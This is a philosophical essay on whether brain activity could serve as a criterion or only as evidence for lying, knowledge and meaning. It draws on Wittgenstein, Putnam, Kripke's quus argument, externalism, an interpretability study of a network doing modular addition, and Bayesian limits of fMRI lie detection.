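A symptom need not always give way to a criterion. Suppose that the red patch has accompanied toothache in thousands of children, and that a boy holds his cheek on the morning of an exam but has no patch. His mother may reasonably conclude that he is pretending. She has used a symptom, the missing patch, to overrule a criterion, his behaviour, without changing what "toothache" means. But she couldn't do this in most cases, because the patch would then no longer accompany toothache and she would have no reason to trust it.

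Lie detection may need only a symptom of lying. Nadelhoffer compares brain-based lie detection with the polygraph, which records bodily reactions that examiners take to accompany deception. No examiner thinks that a fast pulse is a lie, and he says that researchers who use brain scanners aren't looking for the lie itself either. On this description, brain activity is only a symptom, as Pardo and Patterson say.

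### The objection from changing criteria

Nadelhoffer nevertheless thinks that brain activity could become more than a symptom. He mistakes Wittgenstein's angina for influenza, but influenza illustrates his point well. People once recognised it by fever, shivering and coughing. As scientists came to understand the disease, he says, these signs stopped being criteria and became symptoms. He quotes the philosopher James Klagge, who asked in 1989 what would stop neuroscientists from learning so much about the brain that we came to treat brain states as the criteria for mental states, and behaviour as the symptom.

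The history of influenza also shows that people can choose the wrong inner sign. In 1892 the bacteriologist Richard Pfeiffer announced that a bacillus caused the disease, and many doctors believed him until researchers isolated a virus from patients in 1933. If the bacillus had become the criterion of influenza, nobody could have discovered that influenza patients often didn't have it. Doctors could correct the mistake because they could still identify the disease by other means, including its outward signs. Neuroscientists who adopted a brain state as the test of lying would likewise need another way to identify lying, in case they had chosen the wrong state.

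Klagge later wrote that "changing the criteria changes the subject", as quoted in Nuzzaco's (2014) review of his book *Wittgenstein in Exile*. On this view, people who began to call a brain state "lying" would no longer be talking about lying. But Klagge also accepts that some concepts can be extended. Most people now accept that there are unconscious desires, and he thinks it would be excessive to insist that these can't be desires because the word once applied only to conscious ones.

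In the Blue Book, Wittgenstein imagines a similar case, in which dentists find it useful to call a certain kind of painless decay "unconscious toothache". He sees nothing wrong with this, since we could translate the new phrase back into the old language. But he warns that it could make people think someone had made an astonishing discovery about toothache, when the dentists had found only that teeth can decay painlessly. If neuroscientists announced that a witness had lied "unconsciously", a jury would likewise need to know whether the neuroscientists had learned something about the witness or extended the meaning of "lie".

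Nadelhoffer thinks that ordinary speakers have already begun to change their criteria. Pardo and Patterson find it senseless to say that the brain stores knowledge, but he suspects that most people, if asked where knowledge is, would say "in the brain". He has no survey to support this and says the question would need investigating, but he is probably right about what most people would say.

Even so, we would learn little from such a survey about people's criteria for knowledge. A father who says that knowledge is in the brain still finds out whether his daughter knows her seven times table by asking her what seven eights are. If she answered every question correctly but a scan showed no sign of that knowledge, he wouldn't conclude that she didn't know it. His remark about the brain may mean only that she couldn't have learned the table without one, which Pardo and Patterson accept. To show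 that the criteria had changed, researchers would have to ask people what they would say when the answers and the scan disagreed.

### Water, gold and memory

Levy has an objection that doesn't depend on changes in usage. He grants that we pick out mental states by behaviour, but says that behaviour only fixes what our words refer to. He takes this idea from Saul Kripke's work on natural kinds, such as gold, whose members share an underlying nature. People first picked out water as the stuff in rivers and lakes that they drank and that froze at 0°C. Chemists then discovered that this stuff was H₂O. They were investigating water all along, and could report their discovery without anyone first giving the word a new meaning.

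The theory explains how people can be wrong about a whole class of cases. A prospector who called iron pyrites "gold" made a mistake, even if nobody at the time could have corrected him, because the word already referred to a metal with its own nature. If "lying" worked the same way, everyday judgements about who was lying might contain mistakes that only neuroscientists could find.

Levy thinks that sometimes neither the scientific description nor the ordinary one would settle what something is. He imagines finding some H₂O that doesn't freeze at 0°C in otherwise normal conditions. Some philosophers would insist that it was still water, but Levy thinks we might have to decide whether it was, guided by our interests and the details of the case.

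Levy's main psychological example is memory. Researchers began with people's ability to recall the past and found that memory consists of several systems, which handle different things, such as skills and facts. They also found that people can be certain of a memory that is wrong. Levy thinks that certain neural processes might therefore become better criteria for memory than either testimony or behaviour. But researchers had to compare witnesses' accounts with what had happened to discover that confident witnesses are often wrong. They used one kind of behaviour, recalling the past correctly, to correct another, saying that one is sure, without needing a brain state to overrule behaviour.

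Pardo and Patterson describe a harder case, in which a defendant's brain activity supposedly amounts to knowledge of a fact about a crime, though she can do nothing that would show this knowledge. They ask what basis there could be for claiming that she knows it. Levy answers that a person can have a memory without being able to retrieve it, as happens when a word is on the tip of the tongue. That answer works for most forgotten words, because people usually recognise the word when they hear it. It is less convincing if the defendant wouldn't recognise the fact under any circumstances, since the scientist would then have to explain why the brain activity was knowledge of that fact and not just a trace left by the event.

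In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam answers the objection that brain activity might merely accompany a mental state, however perfect the correlation. He replies that the same reasoning would show that light merely accompanies electromagnetic radiation. Anyone who says this has to explain what light is, if it isn't the radiation, and why the two always occur together, whereas physicists who identify light with the radiation don't face those questions. The reply is good, but it needs a theory as thorough as the one physicists have of light, and finding a few brain regions that are more active during lies in a laboratory doesn't provide one.

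### Putnam's diseases and his super-spartans

Hilary Putnam had already attacked the idea that changing the criteria must change the meaning. His paper *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam 1965), first presented in December 1961, argued against logical behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about actual or possible behaviour. By then most defenders of the view had retreated to the weaker claim that some statements about behaviour follow from statements about minds because of what the words mean.

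Putnam compares mental words with the names of diseases. After scientists discovered the polio virus, doctors said that some patients who had shown all the symptoms, but didn't carry the virus, had never had polio. Putnam argues that this didn't change the meaning of "polio". The word had always meant something like the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, so doctors could later find out what that disease was. If "polio" had originally meant the set of symptoms, a doctor who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" before the discovery would have been wrong, because the symptoms sometimes had other causes, and a doctor who said "This may not be polio" about a patient with every textbook symptom would have contradicted himself. Putnam finds it much more natural to say that both doctors were right.

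He thinks "pain" works in a similar way. Pains normally cause people to wince and cry out, but a cause is not made up of its effects and can occur without them. He imagines a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or scream, and who mention their pain only in pleasant, even voices. He then imagines "X-worlders", who go further and won't admit to having pains or even to knowing the word. An X-worlder may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family. If the story makes sense, the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even that they will probably show it.

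Putnam argues that we could distinguish an X-worlder from someone who really felt nothing by examining their brains, in answer to the behaviourist objection that nobody could tell them apart. He supposes, as a simplification, that a characteristic electrical spike accompanies human pain, but admits that finding the spike in X-worlders wouldn't be enough, because their brains might work differently. He then imagines scientists detecting "V-waves" from human brains and decoding them into English sentences that match people's unspoken thoughts. If the same method turned an X-worlder's V-waves into coherent complaints of pain, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Scientists reason in the same way when they conclude from spectral lines in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has tested this by heating cadmium there.

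Putnam treats V-waves as evidence of pain, not as its new criterion. He says scientists might detect another kind of wave from the X-worlders and decode it into boasts about how well they were fooling the people of Earth with their V-waves. The scientists would then have good reason to doubt their earlier conclusion. On his account, we use several signs to apply the word "pain", none of them defines it, and scientists can revise their view of any one of them in light of the others.

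The super-spartans are a serious difficulty for the view that pain must show itself, but they give less support to replacing behaviour with a brain pattern. The V-waves are convincing because they can be decoded as complaints, and Putnam writes that the X-worlders "tell" us about their pains unwillingly. A follower of Wittgenstein could accept these complaints as a strange new way of expressing pain. The brain responses used in lie detection are more like the spike, which Putnam thinks could not settle whether people whose brains might be unlike ours are in pain.

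### The witness whose brain shows no sign of deception

Pardo and Patterson reply to such arguments with an example. A witness says something she knows to be false, meaning to mislead the court, while a scanner finds none of the brain activity that usually accompanies deception. They think it is obvious that she has lied. The reverse case leads to the same result. Levy accepts that a clear example of someone telling the truth while in the supposed lying state would refute the claim that being in that state is lying.

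The example fails to show that our criteria could never change. Before anyone had found the polio virus, a doctor could have described a patient with every symptom and no virus, and his colleagues would have agreed that the patient had polio. They would have been reporting how they used the word at the time, and later doctors would say that the patient did not have polio.

However, the example shows a difference between lying and polio. If the witness knows her statement is false and means to mislead, as we are asked to assume, then she has lied whatever is happening in her brain, because this is what lying is. Polio symptoms never guaranteed polio in that way. So neuroscientists can't discover that the witness wasn't lying unless they discover that she didn't know her statement was false or didn't mean to mislead. The example doesn't show whether a scan could reveal either of these things,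 which are what a court would be trying to find out.

Pardo and Patterson's second reply concerns the purposes of the law. As Levy reports it, they accept that people could adopt neural criteria for words such as "knowledge" and "lies", but say that the words would then express new concepts. They add that the things we now call lies would still occur and would still matter to the law. Levy answers that a discovery need not produce a new concept. If scientists identified depression with a chemical state of the brain, they would probably have learned something about depression. When new knowledge does eliminate a concept, as happened with witches, it is usually because the thing never existed, so nothing remains that could matter to the law.

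Levy may be right about depression, but the comparison with witches doesn't fit lying. People would go on deliberately misleading courts whatever it was called, and courts would want to stop them. A closer comparison is British drink-driving law. It was already an offence to drive while unfit through drink, which the police judged largely from how a driver walked and spoke. In 1967 Parliament also made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The new test was easier to apply, but nobody had discovered that being unfit to drive was the same thing as having a certain amount of alcohol in the blood, and Parliament kept the old offence. It could likewise add an offence defined by a brain state to the existing law on lying, but a person convicted under the new test might not have lied.

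Wittgenstein thought that some changes of this kind would be a loss. Nuzzaco quotes a 1939 lecture in which Wittgenstein imagines a mechanism that reveals the causes of a man's actions so completely that we begin to say he was as much compelled as if a policeman had shoved him. We would then have given up the distinction between the two cases. Wittgenstein did not deny that this could happen, but he said he would be very sorry if it did.

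### Whether belief, knowledge and intention have a hidden nature

Levy's argument works best for things like water, which have a nature that people can refer to long before they discover it. Other things, such as legal tender, have no such nature. When the Bank of England withdraws an old banknote, the note stops being legal tender although nothing in the paper has changed. A chemist can show that a note is forged, but not whether a genuine note is still legal tender.

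Whether someone knows something depends partly on facts outside her head, because nobody can know what is false. A customer who knows that her bank is open stops knowing it when the bank closes, even if she hasn't noticed and nothing in her head has changed. People also have to decide how much evidence knowledge requires, and a court may demand more than a neighbour would.

Putnam compares pain with diseases such as polio, but the comparison may suit belief better. Beliefs help to cause what people do, as a disease helps to cause symptoms, and people can be wrong about their own beliefs, as a man can have polio without knowing it. Putnam notes that pain differs on this second point, since nobody can be in severe pain without knowing it.

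But believers, unlike samples of water, may not all have the same composition. Putnam suggests in a note that a mental state such as preferring one thing to another may depend on how a system is organised, and that very different materials could have the same organisation. If that is also true of belief, its hidden nature isn't a kind of brain activity, although human beings might still have beliefs through some kind of brain activity. Researchers would have to recognise the organisation by what it enabled a person or machine to do, so behaviour would matter more than it does in the chemistry of water.

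There may also be cases in which there is no hidden fact about what a person believes. A man says that he trusts his brother, and would be hurt if anyone doubted it, but counts the money in the drawer after each of his brother's visits. It is unclear whether he believes that his brother is honest. Sorgiovanni explains that, for Wittgenstein, uncertainty about another person's state of mind need not come from a lack of evidence, since the rules of evidence may not settle a case even when we have all the evidence there could be. A chemist who can't identify a liquid assumes that it has some composition she hasn't yet found, but we have no guarantee that there is an undiscovered fact about whether the man believes his brother is honest.

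Intention falls somewhere between the two. Whether a woman was already planning to poison her husband when she bought weedkiller seems to be a fact about her that others might not know, and a brain scan might conceivably help to establish it. But suppose a man puts a bomb on an aeroplane to claim the insurance on its cargo. He is certain the crew will die, but would be delighted if they survived. Lawyers have long argued about whether he intends to kill them. If everyone agrees about what he wanted and foresaw, the only remaining question is whether "intention" should cover foreseen deaths, and no study of his brain could answer it.

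Research on belief might turn out like the research on memory that Levy describes. Neuroscientists might find that one state governs what the man tells people about his brother and another makes him count the money. They would have learned something about him that his behaviour alone didn't show. But if he swore in court that he believed his brother to be honest, the judge would still have to decide which of the two states counts as belief under the law of perjury.

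## Whether inner states settle which rule is followed or what a thought is about

A teacher might learn from a pupil's brain that she can add, but only if she is in fact adding. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that she is adding rather than following another rule that has given the same answers so far. The argument he found in Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about her behaviour, mind or brain settles which rule she is following. Other philosophers have argued that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. If either argument works, even a perfect record of someone's brain would not fully settle what they are thinking.

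### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind, usually a much higher one, and the argument works with any number. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. Perhaps, the sceptic suggests, she has always used "plus" for a function called quus:

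x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 5 for 2 and 3, and 112 for 56 and 56. Every sum the woman has ever done fits both. Kripke asks of his own past sums, "who is to say what function this was?" (quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*).

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and disputes only whether the woman meant addition by "plus". The sceptic doesn't doubt her memory either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets her use every fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes 125 the right answer, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

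She might reply that she learned a method rather than a list of sums. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so she may have meant "quount" by "count", where quounting gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps contained 57 marbles or more. Any further instruction she gives for "count" will contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.

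### What she would have said

A more promising reply is that she was already disposed to give the sum, and would have said 125 if asked earlier. This rules out quus as Kripke first defines it. But some numbers are so long that she would die before finishing them. The sceptic can define a new function that differs from addition only for those numbers, and her dispositions will fit both functions equally well.

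Mistakes cause more trouble for the view that a speaker's dispositions determine what he means. Suppose a man regularly forgets to carry, and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If he means by "plus" whatever function his answers fit, then 28 is correct and he can't add wrongly. Kripke thinks nearly all the objections to dispositions come down to this one. The meaning of "plus" determines what somebody should answer, which can differ from what he is disposed to answer.

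Defenders of dispositions answer that we should ask what a person would say in ideal conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke objects to both ways of specifying those conditions. If they are physical, such as her brain containing a great deal of extra matter, nobody knows what she would say, and she might go mad. If they instead give her the means to carry out her intentions about very large numbers, they assume that she has an intention to add, which is what the defenders were trying to establish.

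Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison fails because the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

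Jared Warren's 2020 account deals with mistakes first. It holds that a person means addition if she almost always gives the sum when she is sober, rested and clear-headed, and if the share of her other answers approaches zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she might meet these conditions while meaning some quus-like function and getting it wrong every time. That is hard to believe of someone who checks her sums and remains satisfied with them, and it is unclear what could make it true. But Warren's account helps little with a man who forgets to carry even when he is well rested.

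### A blueprint of the machine

A plan of the woman's inner workings may not show which rule she follows any better than a list of her answers does. Kripke argued this in a 1984 lecture for calculating machines, which are simpler than brains, and Burgess (2016) sets out the argument from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Every real machine sometimes goes wrong and eventually breaks down, so nobody can say that it adds without setting some of its outputs aside as malfunctions. But a machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no notion of what a machine is supposed to do. If a gear jams, an engineer could say that the machine is failing to add, or that it is perfectly computing a different function, one that has the jammed gear's result as its correct value.

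Jeff Buechner's chapter on the argument, *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), describes this as circular. We have to ignore a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we can't recognise a breakdown until we know that function.

We can tell which function an ordinary calculator is meant to compute, and when it makes a mistake, because people designed it. An eight-digit calculator can't add 1 to 99,999,999, and we know from the manufacturer that this is a limit on its ability to add. The designer's drawing shows how the gears ought to be only because the designer intended them to be that way. If a gear jams, a physical description of the machine lets us predict the number it will produce, but doesn't show that the number is wrong. Kripke asks us to imagine a computer that fell from the sky, with no designer to consult. Burgess says the brain is in the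 same position unless it was made by a god who has told us his intentions.

Several readers of the philosopher Feser's blog post *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) objected that an engineer could tell from an alien calculator's circuits whether it was adding or quadding. They have a point, because she could use the circuits to work out what it would do with 68 and 57 without running it, and no record of its past answers could guarantee that result. But she would still need to know what the calculator was for before she could call any of its answers a mistake.

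### Whether the argument proves too much

Kripke calls the sceptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable". If nobody means anything by any word, the sceptic's words mean nothing either. John McDowell and Barry Stroud conclude that the sceptic wants a fact from which people could learn how to use a word even if they understood nothing beforehand, and that no one should expect to find one. On McDowell's view, to understand "plus" isn't to interpret it, so the regress from "add" to "count" and beyond never starts. This explains well how the sceptic's argument starts, but it doesn't explain what makes 125 correct. Boghossian is sympathetic to the view that the contents of thoughts are basic facts, which nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke calls that kind of answer "desperate" because it leaves the nature of such facts a mystery.

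David Lewis thought that the obvious answer was right. He argued that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", and so a less natural thing to intend, because it means doing something different when the numbers get big, whereas adding means going on in the same way. On this account, the woman's brain and behaviour narrow down what she might mean, and the naturalness of addition settles that she means addition rather than quaddition. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness could cover both the properties in the laws of physics and the functions in mathematics, and Burgess admits that his only response to the idea is an incredulous stare.

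Simplicity is a good guide to interpreting evidence, whether or not it works as an account of meaning. A teacher who has watched a girl do a thousand sums correctly has excellent reason to expect her to get the next one right.

The argument also doesn't support trusting behaviour over brain scans. The sceptic first denies that past behaviour determines meaning, then denies the same of dispositions to behave. In Kripke's solution, people may say that the woman means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. But a whole community has done only a finite number of sums too. If the sceptic's argument shows that brain states don't determine meaning, it shows the same about everything a court or a teacher could observe.

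### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. Sixty hours after 70 o'clock, the hand has gone past the top and points to 17, so 60 + 70 = 17 modulo 113. Because no number above 112 is used, there are only 12,769 pairs to add, and researchers can give the network every one. They can therefore know all its dispositions to answer, and can also examine its mechanism.

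The network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, using the trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores each possible answer, with the highest score going to the one whose angle matches the total.

One circle would not separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. On one of those the network uses, moving from a number to the next turns the point through 14/113 of a circle. Eight such steps make 112/113, almost a full turn, so 25 lands very near 17 and scores nearly as well. On another circle each step is 35/113 of a turn, and there 25 lands almost opposite 17 and scores badly. The researchers' main network used five circles and added up the scores. For numbers a and b and a possible answer c, the total is roughly

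cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than the intact network. The network computes a slightly noisy version of the formula. When they replaced its final scores with the exact formula's, the loss, which measures how far the network falls short of complete confidence in the right answers, dropped to about a fifth of its previous value.

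They had trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800 in all. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, and it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right too. Suppose that 60 and 70 were not among the training pairs, and that early in training the network answered 40. That answer is wrong because the researchers wanted the network to add. Nothing in the network's weights would mark 40 as a mistake, since the same calculations also produced the right answers elsewhere. The training examples don't make it wrong either, because they didn't include this pair. The network was computing a function that agreed with addition on the training pairs and differed from it on most of the others. This function is a real relative of quus, and computing it is a fair description of what a network does when it has memorised its training pairs.

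A later mistake might look different. Suppose that the circles push the output towards 17, but a remnant of the memorised answers pushes it to 40. A physical description alone can't settle which of them is the interference, because both are equally part of the network. Lewis's idea, applied to a machine, supports saying that the network was adding and the remnant interfered, since the rotation makes addition by far the simplest description of what the network is doing.

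Even if we know that a network adds angles, we don't know that it is adding numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. It first converts each number into a discrete logarithm, the power to which some fixed number must be raised to produce it, and then adds the logarithms. A slide rule works the same way. It adds lengths, but it multiplies numbers because its marks follow a logarithmic scale. Without the marks, nothing in the wood would show whether it was for adding or multiplying. Williams and colleagues mention theories on which an inner state represents whatever part of the world it matches in structure. Those theories face a difficulty here, because one structure can match many things.

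Earlier work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that different training settings could lead networks to use qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. We group these networks together because they all do modular addition.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the quus problem to language models. The models they tested were almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had met in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Remedies from the literature often changed the length at which this happened but didn't prevent it. They say that the quus problem predicts this result, but Kripke's sceptical challenge would be just as strong if the models had never failed. The collapse is ordinary evidence that the models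 didn't learn a general method. They come closer to Kripke's point when they remark that other speakers go on correcting a person who misuses "plus", while a model under test is only checked against a fixed list of answers.

### Matching insides, different thoughts

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H₂O but a different chemical, abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "water", and everything in their heads matches, but the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ. If a spaceship brought the double a glass of H₂O and he called it "water", he would be wrong. Human bodies are largely water, so the two men couldn't be exactly alike, but Putnam's similar example with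 two metals avoids this problem.

In 1979 Tyler Burge extended Putnam's conclusion from the meanings of words to thoughts, with an example that depends on other people rather than chemistry. A man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was mistaken. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There he is right when he says the same words, but he has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody around him has a word for just that disease.

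The first man accepts the doctor's correction instead of saying, "That isn't what I meant." This suggests that he had been trying to talk about the same disease as everyone else. A critic could say that he never had a false belief about arthritis, only a true belief about some wider ailment that he described badly, but his reaction counts against that reading.

Critics also point out that the two men on Putnam's planets would behave alike. Both would go to the tap when thirsty, and whatever they have in common explains why. Philosophers call this shared part narrow content. It is often enough for a neuroscientist who only wants to predict behaviour, but usually not for a court. For example, two guests might sleep in identical hotel rooms, one of which later becomes the scene of a murder. A photograph of the room might produce the same response in both brains, but only one guest would be remembering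 the scene of the crime. The police would need the hotel register to tell which.

### What a credit score means

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism to AI. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings. In their story, Lucie applies for a mortgage, a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank refuses the loan. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her credit, so the bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. She points to a neuron in the middle whose first output was 13,483 and asks what that number shows about her, but the bank can't tell her.

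Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place, like someone who examines a krone coin's atoms to find out why it is valuable. Programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs came close to human assessors' scores. In Cappelen and Dever's view, that history and the way people use its scores explain why 550 is about credit. Philosophers devised existing externalist theories for creatures that evolved and grew up among other speakers, so Cappelen and Dever propose to remove what is peculiar to human beings and keep the general pattern.

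They allow that internal states may play some part, and Lucie's case shows how large that part might be. SmartCredit's training history explains why the number it gave her is a credit score, but she also asks whether her income, her late payments or her taste in French films lowered it. The training history was the same for every applicant, so the answer could only come from how SmartCredit processed her own data. The history also doesn't settle what the score estimates. A network trained to match the assessors' scores might be estimating how likely people are to repay, or how an assessor would have judged them. If the assessors were prejudiced, 550 could be correct as an estimate of their judgment but mistaken as an estimate of how likely Lucie is to repay.

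### Correctness from function and history

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea have tried to explain in detail how an inner state could be right or wrong. Dretske began with how tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Information of this kind can't be false, but beliefs can, so in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he added the idea of function. A jay that gets sick from eating a poisonous monarch butterfly avoids monarchs afterwards. Some state of its brain now stops it from eating them, and acquired this function because it indicated monarchs. When a harmless viceroy, which looks similar, triggers the same state, the state is in error.

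Millikan defines functions by the history of selection. Hearts pump blood and also make noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping is what helped our ancestors survive. Something can have a function that it usually fails to perform. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, though most never reach one. Her standard of correctness therefore does not depend on what usually happens. Honeybees inherited their dance because it led earlier bees to nectar often enough. If a dance directs bees to a place where the nectar is gone, the dance is wrong, even if the dancer did nothing unusual.

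Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) uses both a system's history and its internal mechanism to determine what its states represent. He asks which results the system produces reliably, and whether evolution, learning or its own survival explains why it produces them. He then looks for internal states whose relations to the world explain how the system achieves those results. In a neural network, training could play the part that evolution or learning plays in an animal.

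On such a theory, only one of the two wrong answers from the network that adds modulo 113 is an error by the network's own standard. When the network had only memorised answers, training had favoured its weights for producing those answers and had given it no function for 60 and 70, so its answer of 40 was wrong only by the researchers' standard. Training later favoured the rotation mechanism because rotating the points yields the sum. If that mechanism then gave a wrong answer for 60 and 70, it would have failed at what training had selected it to do, whatever the researchers wanted.

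Burgess doubts that natural selection can supply functions. He thinks Darwinians may say what the heart does, but not what it is for. Millikan can reply that by "function" she means only the effect that explains why hearts are still around, which needs no designer. Buechner, as Feser reports, raises a harder objection, that for any program selection might have given us, another would have served our ancestors equally well. Our ancestors never added numbers of a million digits, so a quus-like rule that differs from addition only for such numbers would have kept them alive too. In a 1990 paper Millikan answered this using the example of male hoverflies, which turn to intercept a passing female according to a simple rule. Past flies also conformed to countless eccentric rules, but the simple one explains how they caught females. Like Lewis, she relies on some explanations being better than others,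 and a determined sceptic could ask what makes them better.

Ordinary cases can also be unclear. A frog snaps at passing flies and at pellets that an experimenter throws. The state that triggers its tongue represents either food or just something small, dark and moving, depending on which part of the explanation one stresses. On the second reading, a frog that snaps at a pellet has not made a mistake.

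Relying on history also has a drawback. If a random-number generator happened to produce the same weights as the trained network, the copy would give the same answers by the same mechanism. But it would have no history of selection, so on Millikan's account none of its states would be right or wrong. Many people find that absurd, particularly in the example where lightning accidentally assembles a human being in a swamp. Someone who accepts it can say that mechanism and history together determine content, but that means the mechanism alone does not determine it, since the two networks have the same mechanism.

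### The machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) challenges the opposite view, that the right behaviour is enough. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. The machine could discuss poetry or the weather as well as anyone, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

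Nobody could build this machine, because the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe. Someone who judges intelligence by conversation can therefore still say that an hour of good conversation is excellent evidence of it in the real world. Block could agree, because he needs only the possibility of such a machine to show that intelligence isn't the same as intelligent behaviour. The example also provides a clear case, missing from Pardo and Patterson's account of behaviour, in which looking inside should overrule what we see outside. A judge impressed by the conversation would change her mind if she then found the list.

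Looking up an answer isn't always a sign of ignorance. A girl who remembers that seven eights are 56 knows it, and she wouldn't know it any better if she added up the eights each time. The list in Block's machine seems worse than her memory because we expect someone who understands a conversation to connect its parts. Each entry in the list stands alone, and a programmer could replace one with nonsense without affecting the rest.

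A complete lookup table for addition modulo 113 needs only 12,769 entries, so it is easy to build. It would give the same answers as the rotation network, and nobody could tell them apart without looking inside. Nanda and colleagues watched a network move from memorising answers to using rotations. At regular points in training, they removed everything except the five frequencies that the rotation uses and tested what remained. Its performance improved steadily while the whole network was still failing on pairs it hadn't seen. Someone who tested only the network's answers would have thought it was still memorising.

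## Evidence from correlation: brain-based lie detection and decoded intentions

Nanda and colleagues could find out what a part of their network did by removing it. Neuroscientists who look for lies or intentions in people can rarely do that. Instead, they look for brain activity that accompanies lying or intending, then treat that activity as evidence of the mental state in new cases.

### How the studies work

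*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) describes the design that most of these studies share. Researchers give volunteers known tasks, such as looking at pictures of faces or of houses, and record activity at many places in the brain. They label each recording "face" or "house", and a computer program searches for a boundary between the two sets. The researchers then test the boundary on recordings that were not used to find it. If it sorts most of them correctly, the activity carries information about what the volunteer was looking at. Simpler studies leave out the program and compare average activity during the two tasks.

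Rathkopf and colleagues think this could count as mind reading if, during the test, the volunteer does not deliberately communicate through words or a code and the program works from brain data alone. They allow the researchers to use speech and other behaviour during training, when somebody has to identify the lies by other means.

The sociologist Abend (2016) argues in *What are neural correlates neural correlates of?* that deciding what to label as empathy or morality means taking sides in old philosophical disputes. If researchers label the wrong thing as a lie, a program trained on those labels will learn to detect that thing instead of lying, and may do so very accurately.

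### From the pattern back to the lie

Brain-based lie detection experiments measure how often a pattern of brain activity appears when people lie, but an examiner needs to know how likely it is that someone is lying when the pattern appears. Neuroscientists call this step from brain activity to a mental state a reverse inference, and Bayes' rule shows how weak it can be.

Suppose that a pattern appears in 90% of lies and 20% of true statements, and that one statement in ten is a lie. Out of 1,000 statements, 100 are lies, and 90 of these produce the pattern. The other 900 are true, and 180 of these produce it too. The pattern therefore appears 270 times, and only 90 of those statements are lies:

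P(lie | pattern) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

The pattern is still evidence, since it raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 33%. If half the statements were lies, the same pattern would raise it to 82%. The examiner therefore needs to know how common lying is among the people she tests, and she usually doesn't. If 10% of the statements are lies, her detector would be better at clearing people than at catching them, because only 10 of the 730 statements without the pattern are lies.

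The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. A particular worry with brain scans is that the pattern may appear during many true statements, because most brain regions take part in many activities. Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues (2016) say in *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing for lawyers, that nobody can infer a specific mental process from activity in a particular region alone. That is right if "infer" means "establish". A weaker inference is possible, but it requires knowing how often other mental processes produce the same activity.

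### Brain scans of people told to lie

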